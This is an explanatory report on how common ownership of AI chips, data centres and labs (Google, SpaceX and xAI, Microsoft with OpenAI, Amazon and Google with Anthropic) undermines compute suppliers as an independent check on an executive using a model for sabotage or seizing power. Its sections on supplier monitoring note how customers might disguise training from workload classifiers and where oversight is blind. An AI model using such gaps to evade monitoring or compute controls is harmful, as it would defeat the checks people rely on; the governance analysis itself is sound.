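# Vertical integration of chips, cloud and AI labs as an obstacle to dividing authority over AI

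## The parties that divided authority would keep apart

Under divided authority, separate parties hold the different powers needed to take a dangerous step, so no single party can take it alone. One proposal would apply this to artificial intelligence (AI) through the computers that AI runs on. The most capable AI models need enormous amounts of computing power, or compute, from specialised chips in very large data centres. If the company that builds a model has to get its compute from another company, the supplier can refuse. An executive who wanted to use a powerful model for sabotage or to seize political power would then need a second firm's consent.

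The proposal assumes that the second firm is independent of the first. That has become doubtful, because ownership, investment and long supply contracts now link many of the firms that make chips, run data centres and build models.

### From chip design to trained model

The chain begins with a chip designer, which designs processors but usually owns no factory. The largest is Nvidia, whose share of the AI chip market Narechania put at more than 80 percent in *The AI Technology Stack*. A chip manufacturer then prints the design onto silicon. For the most advanced AI chips, that manufacturer is usually the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC). TSMC depends on lithography machines that only ASML makes, as Sastry, Heim and colleagues explain in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024).

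The chips then go to a data centre operator, which installs them by the thousand with the power supply, cooling and fast networking they need to work on one problem together. The operator keeps the hardware and gives its customer remote access to it, on demand or on a reservation that can last for months, a service known as cloud computing. The customer is the developer, or lab, a company that trains frontier AI models, meaning the most capable ones of the day. The lab supplies the data, algorithms and staff, and receives a trained model.

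A compute supplier is a company that owns or operates data centres and provides their computing power to a developer, and a refusal is its decision to withhold, limit or end that access. The data centre is the natural place for a refusal because its operator supplies access continuously and can stop. A chip maker that regrets a sale can only decline the next one. Engineers have proposed chips that stop working unless an authority keeps renewing a licence, but Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, judged that such off-switches still need research and development.

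AI compute has few large suppliers. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 percent of the AI compute that the research group Epoch AI tracked at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. OpenAI and Anthropic get almost all of their compute from cloud companies, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*. Some suppliers also design chips and run labs, and others have invested in the labs they supply. The OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries, finds that companies in the AI supply chain increasingly own successive stages of production (vertical integration) and hold stakes in one another (crossholdings).

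Developers use compute both to train models and to run them. In training, software processes a vast amount of text and other data and repeatedly adjusts the numbers that determine the model's output. These numbers are called the model weights, and at the end of training they are saved as a set of files. A frontier training run can occupy tens of thousands of closely linked chips for months. Running the finished model, which engineers call inference, means loading the weights onto chips and giving the model questions or tasks. One copy needs comparatively little hardware, but serving millions of people takes a great deal. Sastry and colleagues judged in 2024 that most AI compute already went to inference, even though a single training run uses far more compute than a single answer.

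A supplier therefore has the most control over training and very large deployments. By withholding compute, it can keep a developer from building its next model or from running the current one on a huge scale. It cannot reliably stop an existing model from running at all, because anyone who has the weights can take them to another supplier or run a copy on a modest set of their own chips.

### Custody, provision and command

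Control over a trained model consists of three powers: custody (holding the model weights), provision (supplying the compute) and command (deciding what to use the model for). None of them achieves anything alone, because the weights can't run without compute and an order has no effect unless someone is running the model.

In the usual commercial arrangement, the developer has custody and command, and rents provision from a supplier. This separation is less clear inside the data centre because the weights of a running model sit on the supplier's hardware, but suppliers design their services so that they ordinarily cannot inspect a customer's code and data. A company that owns both a lab and the data centres it uses has all three powers, so its leadership can give an order and have it carried out without involving an outside party.

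The United States tried a division of this kind with its first nuclear weapons. The *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* gave the production of atomic bombs to a new civilian body, the Atomic Energy Commission, which also kept the finished weapons. The armed forces had the aircraft and crews to deliver them, and the President could direct the Commission to hand weapons over. *Presidential unilateral nuclear use authority under Truman*, a history from The President and the Bomb, traces the President's practical control in these years to the fact that the military could not use weapons it did not physically have.

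The division was meant to stop the military from using the bomb on its own initiative. President Harry Truman suspected that commanders would treat it as one more weapon, while he saw it as something "used to wipe out women and children and unarmed people". He never let the armed forces hold more than nine complete bombs. The Commission still held all but a few dozen of roughly 1,000 bombs when Dwight Eisenhower took office in 1953, but by the time he left in 1961, the military held about 90 percent of some 18,000. Wellerstein (2012), in *The Custody Dispute Over the Bomb*, finds that the change came gradually and not from a single decision. Presidents gave way a little at a time as the Cold War made speed more important, later commissioners fought less hard for custody, and new designs sealed the nuclear material inside the weapon, which made it impractical for one agency to hold the core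 and another the casing.

An AI compute supplier differs from the Commission in two ways. The Commission had no veto over the President. Its custody enforced his command against the armed forces, but the Act provided no check on a reckless order from the President himself. A compute supplier has no such superior to obey, so it must judge for itself whether an order is improper. The Act also barred commissioners from any other business or employment, whereas a compute supplier is a business with the developer as its customer.

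### What a supplier can do and what it can see

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposed that compute suppliers act as intermediaries between governments and frontier AI developers, much as banks do when the law makes them check customers' identities, keep records and block certain payments. Suppliers would protect weights, data and algorithms from theft (security) and store information about who used how much compute and when (record keeping). They would also check customers' identities and claims, for example that a large job is what the customer declared (verification), and restrict or end access for customers that break the rules (enforcement). The proposal covers in-house suppliers too, so that a company could not escape the checks by labelling its compute use as internal.

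Heim and colleagues also assessed which of these tasks suppliers could carry out with the technology of early 2024:

| Function | Task | Feasibility in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Security | Protecting a model from theft | Feasible against opportunistic attackers, not against well-resourced and persistent experts |
| Record keeping | Logging customers and their usage | Highly feasible; suppliers already do it |
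| Verification | Confirming identity, telling training from inference, estimating compute used | Feasible or likely feasible for large customers |
| Verification | Checking the content of code or data | Not possible without seeing the code or data directly |
| Enforcement | Cutting off an account | Highly feasible and in wide use |
| Enforcement | Blocking one particular model | Not possible without seeing the code or data directly |

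The middle of the table depends on information that suppliers already collect. They record which chips a customer has rented and for how long for billing, and they monitor power draw and network traffic to maintain the machines. A training run is recognisable because it keeps a very large number of chips steadily busy, exchanging data with one another in regular patterns and sending little to the outside world. Classifiers using this kind of data reached 95 percent accuracy in telling AI workloads apart. Heim and colleagues cautioned that the researchers had mostly generated the test workloads themselves, on a small range of hardware, and that a 5 percent error rate may be too high when a false alarm means reporting a customer to a regulator.

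Newer assessments reach much the same conclusion. Ansari, writing in April 2026, rated cloud access control and the use of billing records as deployable now. He gave workload classification the same rating where customers cooperate, but found no systematic test of it against customers who disguise what they are doing. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) addresses that gap, using routine hardware readings to distinguish training from inference while the operator tries to deceive the classifier. The content of a workload remains hidden. Confidential computing, in which the chip itself certifies selected facts about a job without revealing the rest, might one day let a developer prove what it ran, but Ansari still places this in research and development for large-scale AI. *Beyond Training* (2026) points out a further difficulty with checking inference: training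 customers are few, large and easy to identify, whereas inference consists of a great many small requests, many of them generated by other programs.

Heim and colleagues built their case study on Executive Order 14110, a US order that called for reports on large computing clusters and on foreign customers training large models. A new order revoked it in January 2025, which weakened the legal basis for this reporting.

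A stricter design would move the decision from the supplier to the hardware. Sastry and colleagues describe chips that start a large job only after every party with a vote has signed it cryptographically, and compare this with nuclear weapon locks that need more than one authorised person to open. Ansari classes the idea as speculative because no prototype exists. For now, divided authority over compute depends on people at the supplier deciding to refuse and having an account to switch off.

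### When a refusal is an independent check

A supplier is an independent check on a developer only if it can refuse to supply the developer, knows enough to decide whether it should, and would not lose heavily by refusing.

The first condition is easy to meet technically, as the table shows, but a supplier may have promised not to interrupt service, and a refusal achieves little if the developer can get compute elsewhere. Ansari notes that customers can spread their work over several suppliers or move to another jurisdiction, and that no cloud company can cut off compute on a developer's own premises.

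It is harder for a supplier to know whether an order is improper. A supplier can measure how much compute a developer uses and can often tell what kind of job it is, but an improper order is usually improper because of its purpose. A model writing ordinary business software could use about as much power as the same model writing tools for a cyberattack. Sastry and colleagues argue that anyone with a vote or veto over a training run must know its relevant features, some of which will be commercially or personally sensitive. Confidential computing could let a developer prove selected facts about its workload, but it also hides the workload from the owner of the hardware, so a supplier that offers it may know less than before unless it requires those proofs.

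Sastry and colleagues warn that cloud companies have a profit incentive to grant too much access to compute. They propose that regulation determine who gets compute and that cloud companies only carry out the decision. This would take the choice away from the cloud companies, but it would also make the government the second party, which offers no protection when the government gives the improper order.

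The conditions can conflict. A supplier with close ties to a developer may learn more about its models than an outsider would, and so be better able to judge an order, but it would also have much more to lose by refusing it.

A small calculation shows what is at stake in keeping the parties separate. Suppose that an improper order goes ahead only if two parties both consent, and that each refuses such orders 80 percent of the time. The figure is purely illustrative. Each party then consents 20 percent of the time, and if the two decide independently, the chance that the order passes is

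0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04,

or 4 percent. Now merge the two into one party that makes one decision, with the same 80 percent refusal rate. The order passes 20 percent of the time, five times as often. Nobody in the merged company needs to be any less scrupulous than before. The whole loss comes from having one judgement where there used to be two.

Requiring a second party's consent also stops some orders that ought to go through. If two parties each wrongly refuse 5 percent of proper orders, and decide independently, together they block nearly 10 percent. Sastry and colleagues raise this objection to vetoes in general, arguing that well-meant veto rights can block desirable progress, including progress towards the goals they were meant to serve.

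The 4 percent figure also assumes that the two decisions are statistically independent, meaning that one party's consent does not change the probability that the other will consent. This is a stronger requirement than separate ownership. If the decisions have a correlation of ρ (0 for no connection, 1 for decisions that always match), the chance that the improper order passes is 0.04 + 0.16ρ. At a correlation of 0.5 it is 12 percent, three times the independent figure, even without a merger. The decisions of two legally separate firms could easily be that correlated if both firms have heard the same false account of the order's purpose, or if both stand to gain from the same sale.

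## Companies that own chips, data centres and a lab

In a fully integrated company, the compute supplier and the developer are both departments, so one board of directors oversees custody, provision and command. Employees can still object to an order, and some have formal power to delay one, but their superiors all report to the same chief executive.

Google is the most complete example. It designs its own AI chips, called tensor processing units (TPUs), installs them in its own data centres, and trains its Gemini models at its own lab, Google DeepMind. Demis Hassabis, the lab's co-founder, told staff in August 2026, "We are the only company that has the full stack" (*The next chapter of our AI momentum*). Google also sells TPU capacity to other companies, including Anthropic, a rival lab in which it holds a stake.

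### Who could refuse a Gemini training run

Google does not have enough of the chips that large training runs need. Its search and cloud businesses and its AI lab all compete for TPUs, according to a Bloomberg article republished by Advisor Perspectives (2026). The cloud business had a backlog of more than $460 billion in contracted work, so chips used for Gemini might otherwise have gone to paying customers.

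Google therefore refuses compute to its own staff quite often. Andrew Dai, a former researcher at the lab, wanted to build a model that understood images better, but concluded that he could not get the computing power inside Google and left to found a company. He also recalled that one large training run in 2024 led Google to pause some other research projects for about three months, which caused some people to abandon their work. In these accounts, Google refuses compute based on priorities, such as whether a project will improve the next Gemini or bring in revenue, and never because of what the finished model might do.

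Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google and its parent company Alphabet, sets those priorities, so he is the person best placed to refuse the next big training run. Techzine's *Google prioritizes AGI over cloud customers* reports that, when asked on an earnings call in July 2026 how Google divides its TPUs, he put the development of its own models ahead of cloud customers. On the same call, he told investors why Google needed that run, acknowledging that it needed a more capable base model to catch up with its rivals, according to The Decoder.

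Two executives below Pichai could also stand in the way. Koray Kavukcuoglu runs Google DeepMind, oversees Gemini's development and reports to Pichai. Amin Vahdat is chief technologist for AI and infrastructure, according to Google's *Featured authors* page, and press reports of his appointment in late 2025 said he also reported to Pichai. Vahdat is the closest thing Google has to a compute supplier, but he has the same boss as Kavukcuoglu, his customer.

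Google also has safety reviews, but they mostly apply later, when a model is about to leave the company. Under Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), staff test a new model before its first external release to see whether it has reached a "critical capability level", the minimum abilities with which it could cause severe harm if nobody added safeguards. If a model reaches such a level for misuse, Google must reduce the remaining risk to an acceptable level before releasing it, but not before using it internally or developing it further. For models that could greatly speed up AI research, this condition also covers high-risk internal use. The only condition for continuing to develop a model is that Google protects its weights against theft or tampering.

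The framework defines misuse as harm by "threat actors" who use a released or stolen model. This definition fits a terrorist or a foreign spy much better than it fits a senior executive who is authorized to use the model.

More people can block a model at the release stage. The lab's Launch Review forum approves model releases, according to Google's *Progress Report* (2026). David Bledin, who leads Google's Responsible AI team, said on an investor call held by Alphabet (2026) in November that the product team cannot proceed on its own if severe risks remain after safeguards. The decision then goes to the Trust & Compliance Committee, a group of senior Google executives. Bledin added that outright delays over unresolved disputes are "pretty rare", because teams work through objections during development.

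An objection could come earlier. The Decoder notes that DeepMind also has a Responsibility and Safety Council, which reviews projects against Google's AI principles. An AGI Futures Council, whose members include some of Alphabet's directors, advises on the long-term risks of artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI that can match people at most intellectual work, but it does not approve runs.

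| Decision | Who could refuse | To whom they answer |
|---|---|---|
| Giving the run its chips | Pichai and other senior leaders | Alphabet's board |
| Starting the run | Kavukcuoglu, head of Google DeepMind | Pichai |
| Operating the data centres | Vahdat, head of AI infrastructure | Pichai |
| Releasing the model | Launch Review forum | Google DeepMind's management |
| Releasing it despite severe remaining risk | Trust & Compliance Committee | Pichai |
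| Replacing the chief executive | Alphabet's board | Shareholders |

The last row matters less at Alphabet than at most large companies. Its founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, together held slightly more than half of the shareholder votes in 2025, so they can replace the board if they agree.

This much internal review probably catches many careless decisions, but it does less to stop an improper order from the top. If every reviewer follows the chief executive's lead, they all reach the same decision, so several reviewers stop no more improper orders than one would.

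Ordinary employees can refuse in a different way, by resigning. Several said publicly that they had resigned over an April 2026 agreement that lets the US military use Google's technology, according to Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026). Resignations can embarrass a company and deprive it of talent, but the chips keep running under the control of the people who stay.

### How DeepMind lost its independence

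DeepMind's founders saw this problem early and tried to solve it through an agreement with Google. When Google bought the London lab in 2014, press reports said that the founders had asked for an ethics board as part of the deal and that Google had agreed to set one up. Google never published the board's membership, so outsiders could not judge how independent it was or whether it could block anything.

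In May 2021 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that DeepMind's founders had gone on to spend years negotiating for a stronger arrangement, a separate legal structure similar to a nonprofit's, because DeepMind's leaders thought no single company should control the powerful AI they hoped to build. Google had ended the talks, and DeepMind's staff learned of this in April 2021.

Two years later, Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI lab, to catch up after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Compute had been unusually decentralised at Brain. Researchers received credits to buy chip time on an internal market where prices moved with demand, and some pooled their credits or borrowed them from colleagues on holiday. Former staff told Bloomberg that access now depends much more on whether a project serves Gemini. Anna Goldie, who left to found a company, said she no longer had to ask "like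 10 layers above me for permission".

The lab's separate chain of command weakened next. In 2025 Pichai made Kavukcuoglu, then DeepMind's chief technology officer, Google's chief AI architect as well. He would report directly to Pichai in the new job and still report to Hassabis in the old one, according to a memo seen by Reuters. In August 2026 Hassabis stopped running the lab day to day and became its chair and Alphabet's chief scientist, and Kavukcuoglu took over as a senior vice president under Pichai. Hassabis said this was his own choice, so that he could concentrate on the larger questions around AGI. Nolan (2026), in *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*, put the change in the context of delayed models and a string of departures.

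DeepMind's history shows that autonomy gives a lab little protection when its owner can withdraw it. Google could agree to an ethics board in 2014 without giving up any control, because it still owned the lab and its computers. DeepMind also asked for a separate legal structure, which might have put some decisions beyond Google's control, but Google refused. DeepMind lost autonomy in steps, much as the Atomic Energy Commission gradually lost custody of American nuclear weapons. The reported reasons for the later changes were commercial, and none of this shows that Google overruled DeepMind on a question of safety.

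### SpaceX and xAI

Elon Musk founded the lab xAI, which makes the Grok models, in 2023. His rocket company SpaceX acquired it on 2 February 2026, according to SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed before the company sold shares to the public. SpaceX accounted for the purchase as a transaction between companies under common control, because Musk already controlled both. The merger put an integrated lab inside a much larger company, but it did not remove an independent supplier, because xAI already had its own data centres. SpaceX now also leases some of its compute to rival developers.

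SpaceX has two main classes of shares. Class A shares, which the public can buy, have one vote each, and Class B shares have ten. Class B holders also elect a majority of the board on their own, and Musk controls that class. He held 85.1 percent of all votes before the listing, according to Axios' *Elon Musk's SpaceX IPO filing is out* (2026), and would hold more than 82 percent afterwards, according to Digital Journal's *All in on Musk, SpaceX's self-declared 'dream weaver'* (2026). He is also chief executive, chief technology officer and chairman.

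Only a vote of the Class B shares can remove Musk from these positions. A group of investment funds objected to this in a letter, pointing out that he could lose his job only by voting against himself, Fortune (2026) reported. SpaceX also counts as a "controlled company" under Nasdaq's rules and told investors it would use some of the exemptions this allows. For example, Nasdaq normally requires most directors to be independent of management, but exempts controlled companies.

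Google's chief executive answers to a board he does not control and to two founders who might disagree with him or with each other. At SpaceX, Musk can give an order as chief executive, chair the board that reviews it, and outvote any shareholders who object. He and the other directors still have legal duties to the company, which a court could enforce. But a model could carry out a harmful instruction in an afternoon, long before a lawsuit that takes months or years is decided.

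SpaceX is less integrated than Google in that it trains its models on chips from Nvidia, but a merger with Tesla, the carmaker that Musk also runs, could change this. Tesla designs AI chips for its cars and robots, so a merger would put a chip designer in the same company as the data centres and the lab. In October 2026 the boards of both companies formed committees to explore a merger, according to *Tesla and SpaceX take first step towards merger, would dilute all shareholders* (Dow, 2026).

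### Meta, Microsoft and Amazon

Meta trains its own models in its own data centres and designs some of its own chips. Głowicka and Málek noted in *Digital Empires Reinforced?* (2024) that Meta does not run a public cloud service. Its compute therefore exists mainly for its own use. Mark Zuckerberg, its founder, chairman and chief executive, holds a majority of the shareholder votes. However, Meta has made a deal to use Google's TPUs, so it depends for part of its compute on a competitor that could, in principle, refuse access.

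Microsoft and Amazon are better known for supplying other companies' labs, but both also build models. Microsoft introduced its MAI models in 2025 and has its own Maia chips. Amazon has sold its Nova models since late 2024 and designs the Trainium chip. When either company trains one of these models in its own data centres, it is as integrated as Google. Neither has a majority shareholder, so their boards can overrule a chief executive more easily than Meta's or SpaceX's can.

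### The suppliers that remain outside

Even Google needs other companies to make its chips. The Next Web's *Google has sold so much TPU capacity* names the chip companies Broadcom, MediaTek and Marvell as partners on Google's chips for running models. Such partners help turn a design into a chip that TSMC's factories can produce.

These companies learn a fair amount about the hardware. TSMC has to know a chip's physical layout to print it, and it knows how many it has made, so it can estimate how much compute a customer will soon have. It may also question large orders. According to Lightsource, the analyst Dylan Patel has said that Google had to go back to TSMC and justify a sudden request for more capacity. If so, a manufacturer can make Google explain itself, although in this case the explanation was about demand for chips.

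After delivery, TSMC and Broadcom have no ordinary way to see which model is running on a chip or who is giving it instructions, and they cannot turn the chip off. Refusing future orders would eventually hurt any developer badly, since very few factories can make such chips, but Google would keep every TPU it already had. Nvidia's power over SpaceX, which depends on it for chips, is limited in the same way.

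Electricity is harder to do without, because a data centre needs it every second. Local authorities can also refuse permission for new sites. On Alphabet's November call, an investor relations manager said that data centre growth had become "a focal point" in many states during the US elections. But such objections are about electricity bills, water and land, and they affect future buildings more than existing ones. Google is also taking over part of its energy supply. Amanda Peterson Corio, its head of energy, cited the purchase of Intersect, an energy developer, as one of the moves that help it build faster and with more certainty.

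### The case for integration

Companies have good reasons to own the whole chain, most of them unrelated to avoiding oversight. One is cost. Głowicka and Málek estimated in early 2024 that a company building a model in-house had to spend $350 million to $400 million on equipment and buildings before it could start, including about $240 million for 6,000 Nvidia chips at $40,000 each. Frontier training runs now need many times more chips. A company that owns its chips can use them for training one month and for serving customers the next, and it can spread the cost over search, advertising and cloud services. Ownership also helps in a shortage, when chip makers ration supply and smaller buyers wait.

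Engineers can also design the chips and the models together. A lab that knows what its next models will need can ask for more memory or faster links between chips, and the chip team can warn the lab about designs that will run badly. Owning a data centre does not bring this benefit by itself. *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) reports that SpaceX leased out its Colossus 1 site after struggling to use it for Grok, partly because the site mixed generations of Nvidia chips.

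Co-design may not require common ownership. Anthropic trains on TPUs that belong to Google, and a long contract can give a customer a say in the next chip's design. Goldie, whose new company raised $335 million, said she had found about as much computing power outside Google as Google had offered her to stay. Her company does not train frontier models, so this is weak evidence about the largest training runs. Still, it suggests that separation would make advanced AI work somewhat less efficient, but not impossible.

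Security is a stronger argument for integration. When a lab rents compute, its weights run on another company's machines, so an attacker can try to get in through either firm. An integrated company has one security team and fewer outsiders with access. This protects well against thieves and foreign intelligence services, who may be the more likely threat. It gives no protection against anyone the company has authorised to use the weights.

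Defenders of integration can also argue that it makes accountability clearer. If an integrated company's model causes harm, a regulator or court does not need to work out whether the lab or its supplier was at fault, and neither can blame the other. Google applies a similar idea internally. Bledin told investors that the people who own a product are responsible for both its commercial success and its risks, so that they cannot treat safety as somebody else's job. But *Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024) warns that whoever controlled a sufficiently advanced AI system could gain power far beyond the economy.

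The accountability argument is more convincing for careless products than for attempts to seize political power. A company that releases a careless product can expect lawsuits, fines and lost customers, and a single responsible owner has good reason to avoid them. An executive who used a model to seize political power would be trying to escape the courts and regulators that impose those penalties. Someone would have to stop him before he succeeded, but in an integrated company, the people who could do so all work for him.

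## The Microsoft, Amazon and Google deals with OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI and Anthropic are separate companies with their own boards. They rent compute from the companies that run most of their data centres, which could in principle refuse to supply them. But Microsoft, Amazon and Google have bought large stakes in the two labs, signed supply contracts with them worth hundreds of billions of dollars, and begun selling the labs' models to their own cloud customers. How independent the labs remain in these partnerships, as the companies call them, depends on the terms. Some terms give a supplier a say in what the lab does, while others give it only a share of the lab's money.

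### The terms of a partnership

In January 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), one of two federal agencies that enforce competition law, ordered five companies to hand over details of Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and of Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. A year later the FTC (2025) published a staff report on what it had learned.

The staff found that the cloud companies held significant equity in the labs and certain rights to a share of their revenue. Equity gains value when investors expect the lab to do well, while a revenue share brings in money with every sale, even if the lab is making a loss. Neither necessarily gives the holder a say in the lab's decisions. A company can issue shares without votes, and an investor may get a board seat, a non-voting observer at board meetings, or neither.

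The cloud companies also had some rights of consultation, control and exclusivity, which varied by deal. An exclusivity clause might oblige a lab to buy all its compute from one supplier, or to sell its models only through that supplier's cloud. Exclusivity ties the two firms closely together, but it also makes a supplier's refusal to provide compute far more effective, because the lab isn't permitted to buy it elsewhere.

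In return for the investment, the labs agreed to spend a large part of it on the investor's cloud services, so some of the money came back to the investor as revenue. The partners also shared compute, intellectual property and confidential technical and business information. The staff thought this sharing could give the cloud companies knowledge that others lacked, and that the partnerships could make it harder for a lab to change supplier. They did not conclude that the deals were illegal, and merger authorities have not blocked them.

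The FTC staff studied the deals as they were in 2024. The companies have since renegotiated them, and the sums have grown more than tenfold.

### Microsoft and OpenAI

Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019, and OpenAI agreed to run exclusively on Azure, Microsoft's cloud. In 2020 Microsoft obtained an exclusive licence to OpenAI's language model GPT-3. In January 2023 it made a much larger investment, which press reports put at $10 billion, but it still had no seat on OpenAI's board. After the board briefly removed the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, Microsoft took a non-voting observer's seat, which it gave up in July 2024.

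Microsoft's exclusivity as OpenAI's cloud provider weakened in stages. In January 2025 Microsoft let OpenAI buy new capacity elsewhere but kept a right of first refusal, so OpenAI had to offer Microsoft the business first. The companies renegotiated almost all of their agreement in October 2025, when OpenAI turned its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. Under the terms OpenAI (2025) announced, Microsoft held roughly 27 percent of the new company, a stake then worth about $135 billion. OpenAI committed to buy a further $250 billion of Azure services, and Microsoft lost its right of first refusal.

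Microsoft owns 27 percent of OpenAI, a stake that at most companies would bring considerable influence over who sits on the board. But the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that oversees OpenAI, appoints the company's directors. Microsoft therefore has a large financial interest in OpenAI's models but no control over them.

The October agreement extended Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, including models that OpenAI builds after reaching AGI, subject to unspecified "appropriate safety guardrails". Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's research were due to end in 2030 or when an independent panel confirmed that OpenAI had reached AGI, whichever came first. That research included the confidential methods used to develop models, as well as models that OpenAI kept for internal use. It excluded model weights, model architecture and the code for running and fine-tuning models,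 so the earlier end date did not apply to Microsoft's rights to those.

Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's models weakens the separation between supplier and lab. Microsoft already provides compute. If the licence also gives it working copies of the weights, its own executives decide what those copies do, and it could run an OpenAI model for an improper purpose without anyone at OpenAI agreeing. The licence presumably forbids some uses, but to enforce those limits OpenAI would first have to find out what was happening inside Microsoft's data centres. The companies have not said how Microsoft receives the weights or what it may not do with them.

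OpenAI did obtain one limit on how its supplier, Microsoft, could use compute. The October agreement allowed Microsoft to pursue AGI alone or with other companies, but if it used OpenAI's IP for this before OpenAI had declared AGI, its models would be subject to compute thresholds. These thresholds were "significantly larger" than the systems used to train the leading models of the time, so they would not have constrained Microsoft soon. The agreement is still a rare example of a contract between two AI companies that limits the size of a training run.

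In April 2026 OpenAI (2026) and Microsoft (2026) again announced new terms, in identical words. Microsoft's licence still runs through 2032 but is no longer exclusive. OpenAI may now sell all its products through any cloud. Previously, only Azure could offer OpenAI's API, the interface through which other companies' software uses its models. Microsoft remains the "primary cloud partner", and new products appear first on Azure unless Microsoft cannot support them and chooses not to.

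Under the April terms, Microsoft also stopped paying OpenAI a revenue share. OpenAI will keep paying Microsoft the same percentage as before through 2030, up to a total cap. Neither company gave the percentage or the cap. The news article *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft* puts the share at 20 percent, and the aggregator Particle News reports a cap of $38 billion. Both figures are plausible.

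Under the October terms, OpenAI's payments were to continue until the expert panel confirmed AGI. OpenAI therefore had a financial reason to announce AGI early, and Microsoft had one to dispute it. The April terms removed that conflict by making the payments independent of technical progress. The companies did not mention the expert panel, the research rights or the compute thresholds in April, so it is unclear which of these still apply.

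Microsoft received $24.1 billion in revenue from its commercial agreements with OpenAI in the year to June 2026, according to its annual report, as cited by CentrumXP, a Polish technology site. That figure covers both Azure services and Microsoft's share of OpenAI's revenue. It is about twice the amount Microsoft had invested in OpenAI since 2019, which was $11.9 billion of a promised $13 billion. Much of the revenue goes towards building and running data centres, so the profit is far smaller. *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again* (Foley, 2026) reported that OpenAI accounted for 45 percent of Microsoft's $625 billion backlog of cloud orders, or about $281 billion.

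OpenAI has disclosed far less than Anthropic, and outsiders have to piece together its side of these deals from announcements and its partners' accounts. *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages* (Wehner, 2026) reports that OpenAI submitted a confidential draft of a stock market filing in June 2026. The company had not published a filing by mid-November.

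### Anthropic's shareholders without votes

Between 2023 and 2025, Amazon bought $8 billion of Anthropic's convertible notes, which are loans the lender can exchange for shares at a price set in advance. In April 2026, Anthropic announced that Amazon would invest another $5 billion immediately and up to $20 billion later.

The current size of Amazon's and Google's stakes became public when Anthropic listed on the stock market. On 26 October, Anthropic published its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which US law requires before a company sells shares to the public. Its shares began trading on 19 November at a price that valued the company at $1.5 trillion. Amazon has 14.6 percent, worth about $161 billion at the offer price, and Google has 13.4 percent, worth about $147 billion, according to the final prospectus as reported in *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after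 today's IPO* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Amazon had invested about $18 billion and Google about $33 billion, including the shares Google bought at the listing.

None of these shares has a vote. Anthropic created a separate class of stock, Class N, mainly for its business partners. Class N shares earn the same money as ordinary shares but carry no voting rights except where the law requires them. If Amazon sells its shares to an unconnected buyer, they generally become voting shares.

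Even an investor with voting rights would have little power over Anthropic's board, because the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial interest in Anthropic, chose most of the directors. The seven co-founders hold 50.1 percent of the votes on most other matters through a company they set up. Formally, then, Anthropic's leaders answer to the trust and to one another, and Amazon and Google have no votes to block or force a decision.

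Google's position looked much the same before the listing. Court documents made public in early 2025 showed that it owned about 14 percent of Anthropic and had no voting control, board seats or observer rights, according to Allocations, a company that sells services to private investors. Press reports at the time said its contract capped the stake at 15 percent. Google has since invested many billions more, but its percentage has hardly changed because Anthropic has also issued shares to other investors. Some limit on the stake remains. Google agreed to buy another $10 billion of shares in the listing, but the contract allowed for a smaller purchase, with the rest going to Anthropic as a loan, if the full amount would have taken Google past an ownership threshold, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%* (2026).

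Amazon's limit is weaker. Its notes can convert into shares only while its stake is at or below 12 percent, but Lichtenberg reports that Amazon "chose not to waive" this cap for the listing, which implies that it could have. Technopolis News' *Amazon and Google to hold nearly 30% of Anthropic after IPO* (2026) reports that the notes convert at about $2.09 or $5.05 a share, depending on the year Amazon bought them, against an offer price of $83. If Amazon converted them all, it would own 23.6 percent of Anthropic. The extra shares would have no votes either, so the cap makes little difference to who controls Anthropic, though it does affect how Amazon's stake appears to regulators and in its accounts.

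Some of the promised money also comes with conditions. Anthropic published many of its financing contracts with the S-1, and *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Google can make $30 billion of its funding depend on revenue targets, which are blacked out. Such a condition rewards Anthropic for growing quickly but does not let Google choose how Anthropic grows or which customers it serves.

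According to capefearadvisors, in *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, Amazon's quarterly report describes a credit facility for Anthropic that becomes available in steps as Amazon delivers compute, and closes 30 months after the listing. If Amazon stopped delivering, Anthropic would lose access to some of this finance as well as the chips, so a refusal would hurt it more than one from a supplier that only rented out computers.

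### Compute that Anthropic must pay for

Anthropic has promised to pay its suppliers whether or not it uses their compute. The minimum is about $121.3 billion to Google between April 2026 and July 2033, and $110 billion to Amazon between May 2026 and April 2036. It owes Microsoft at least $44.9 billion on similar terms, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean 2026). With other suppliers included, its cloud commitments total at least $475 billion, and chip leases could raise that to $750 billion, according to *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn 2026).

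Anthropic's minimum payments to Google and Amazon average about $27.5 billion a year over the contracts. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent $9.7 billion on compute and infrastructure for research and development and $2.4 billion on serving customers, an annual rate of about $24 billion. Its yearly commitments to two suppliers are therefore slightly larger than its recent spending on these two purposes with all its suppliers. Its customers have made no similar commitment, and many can leave with little or no notice.

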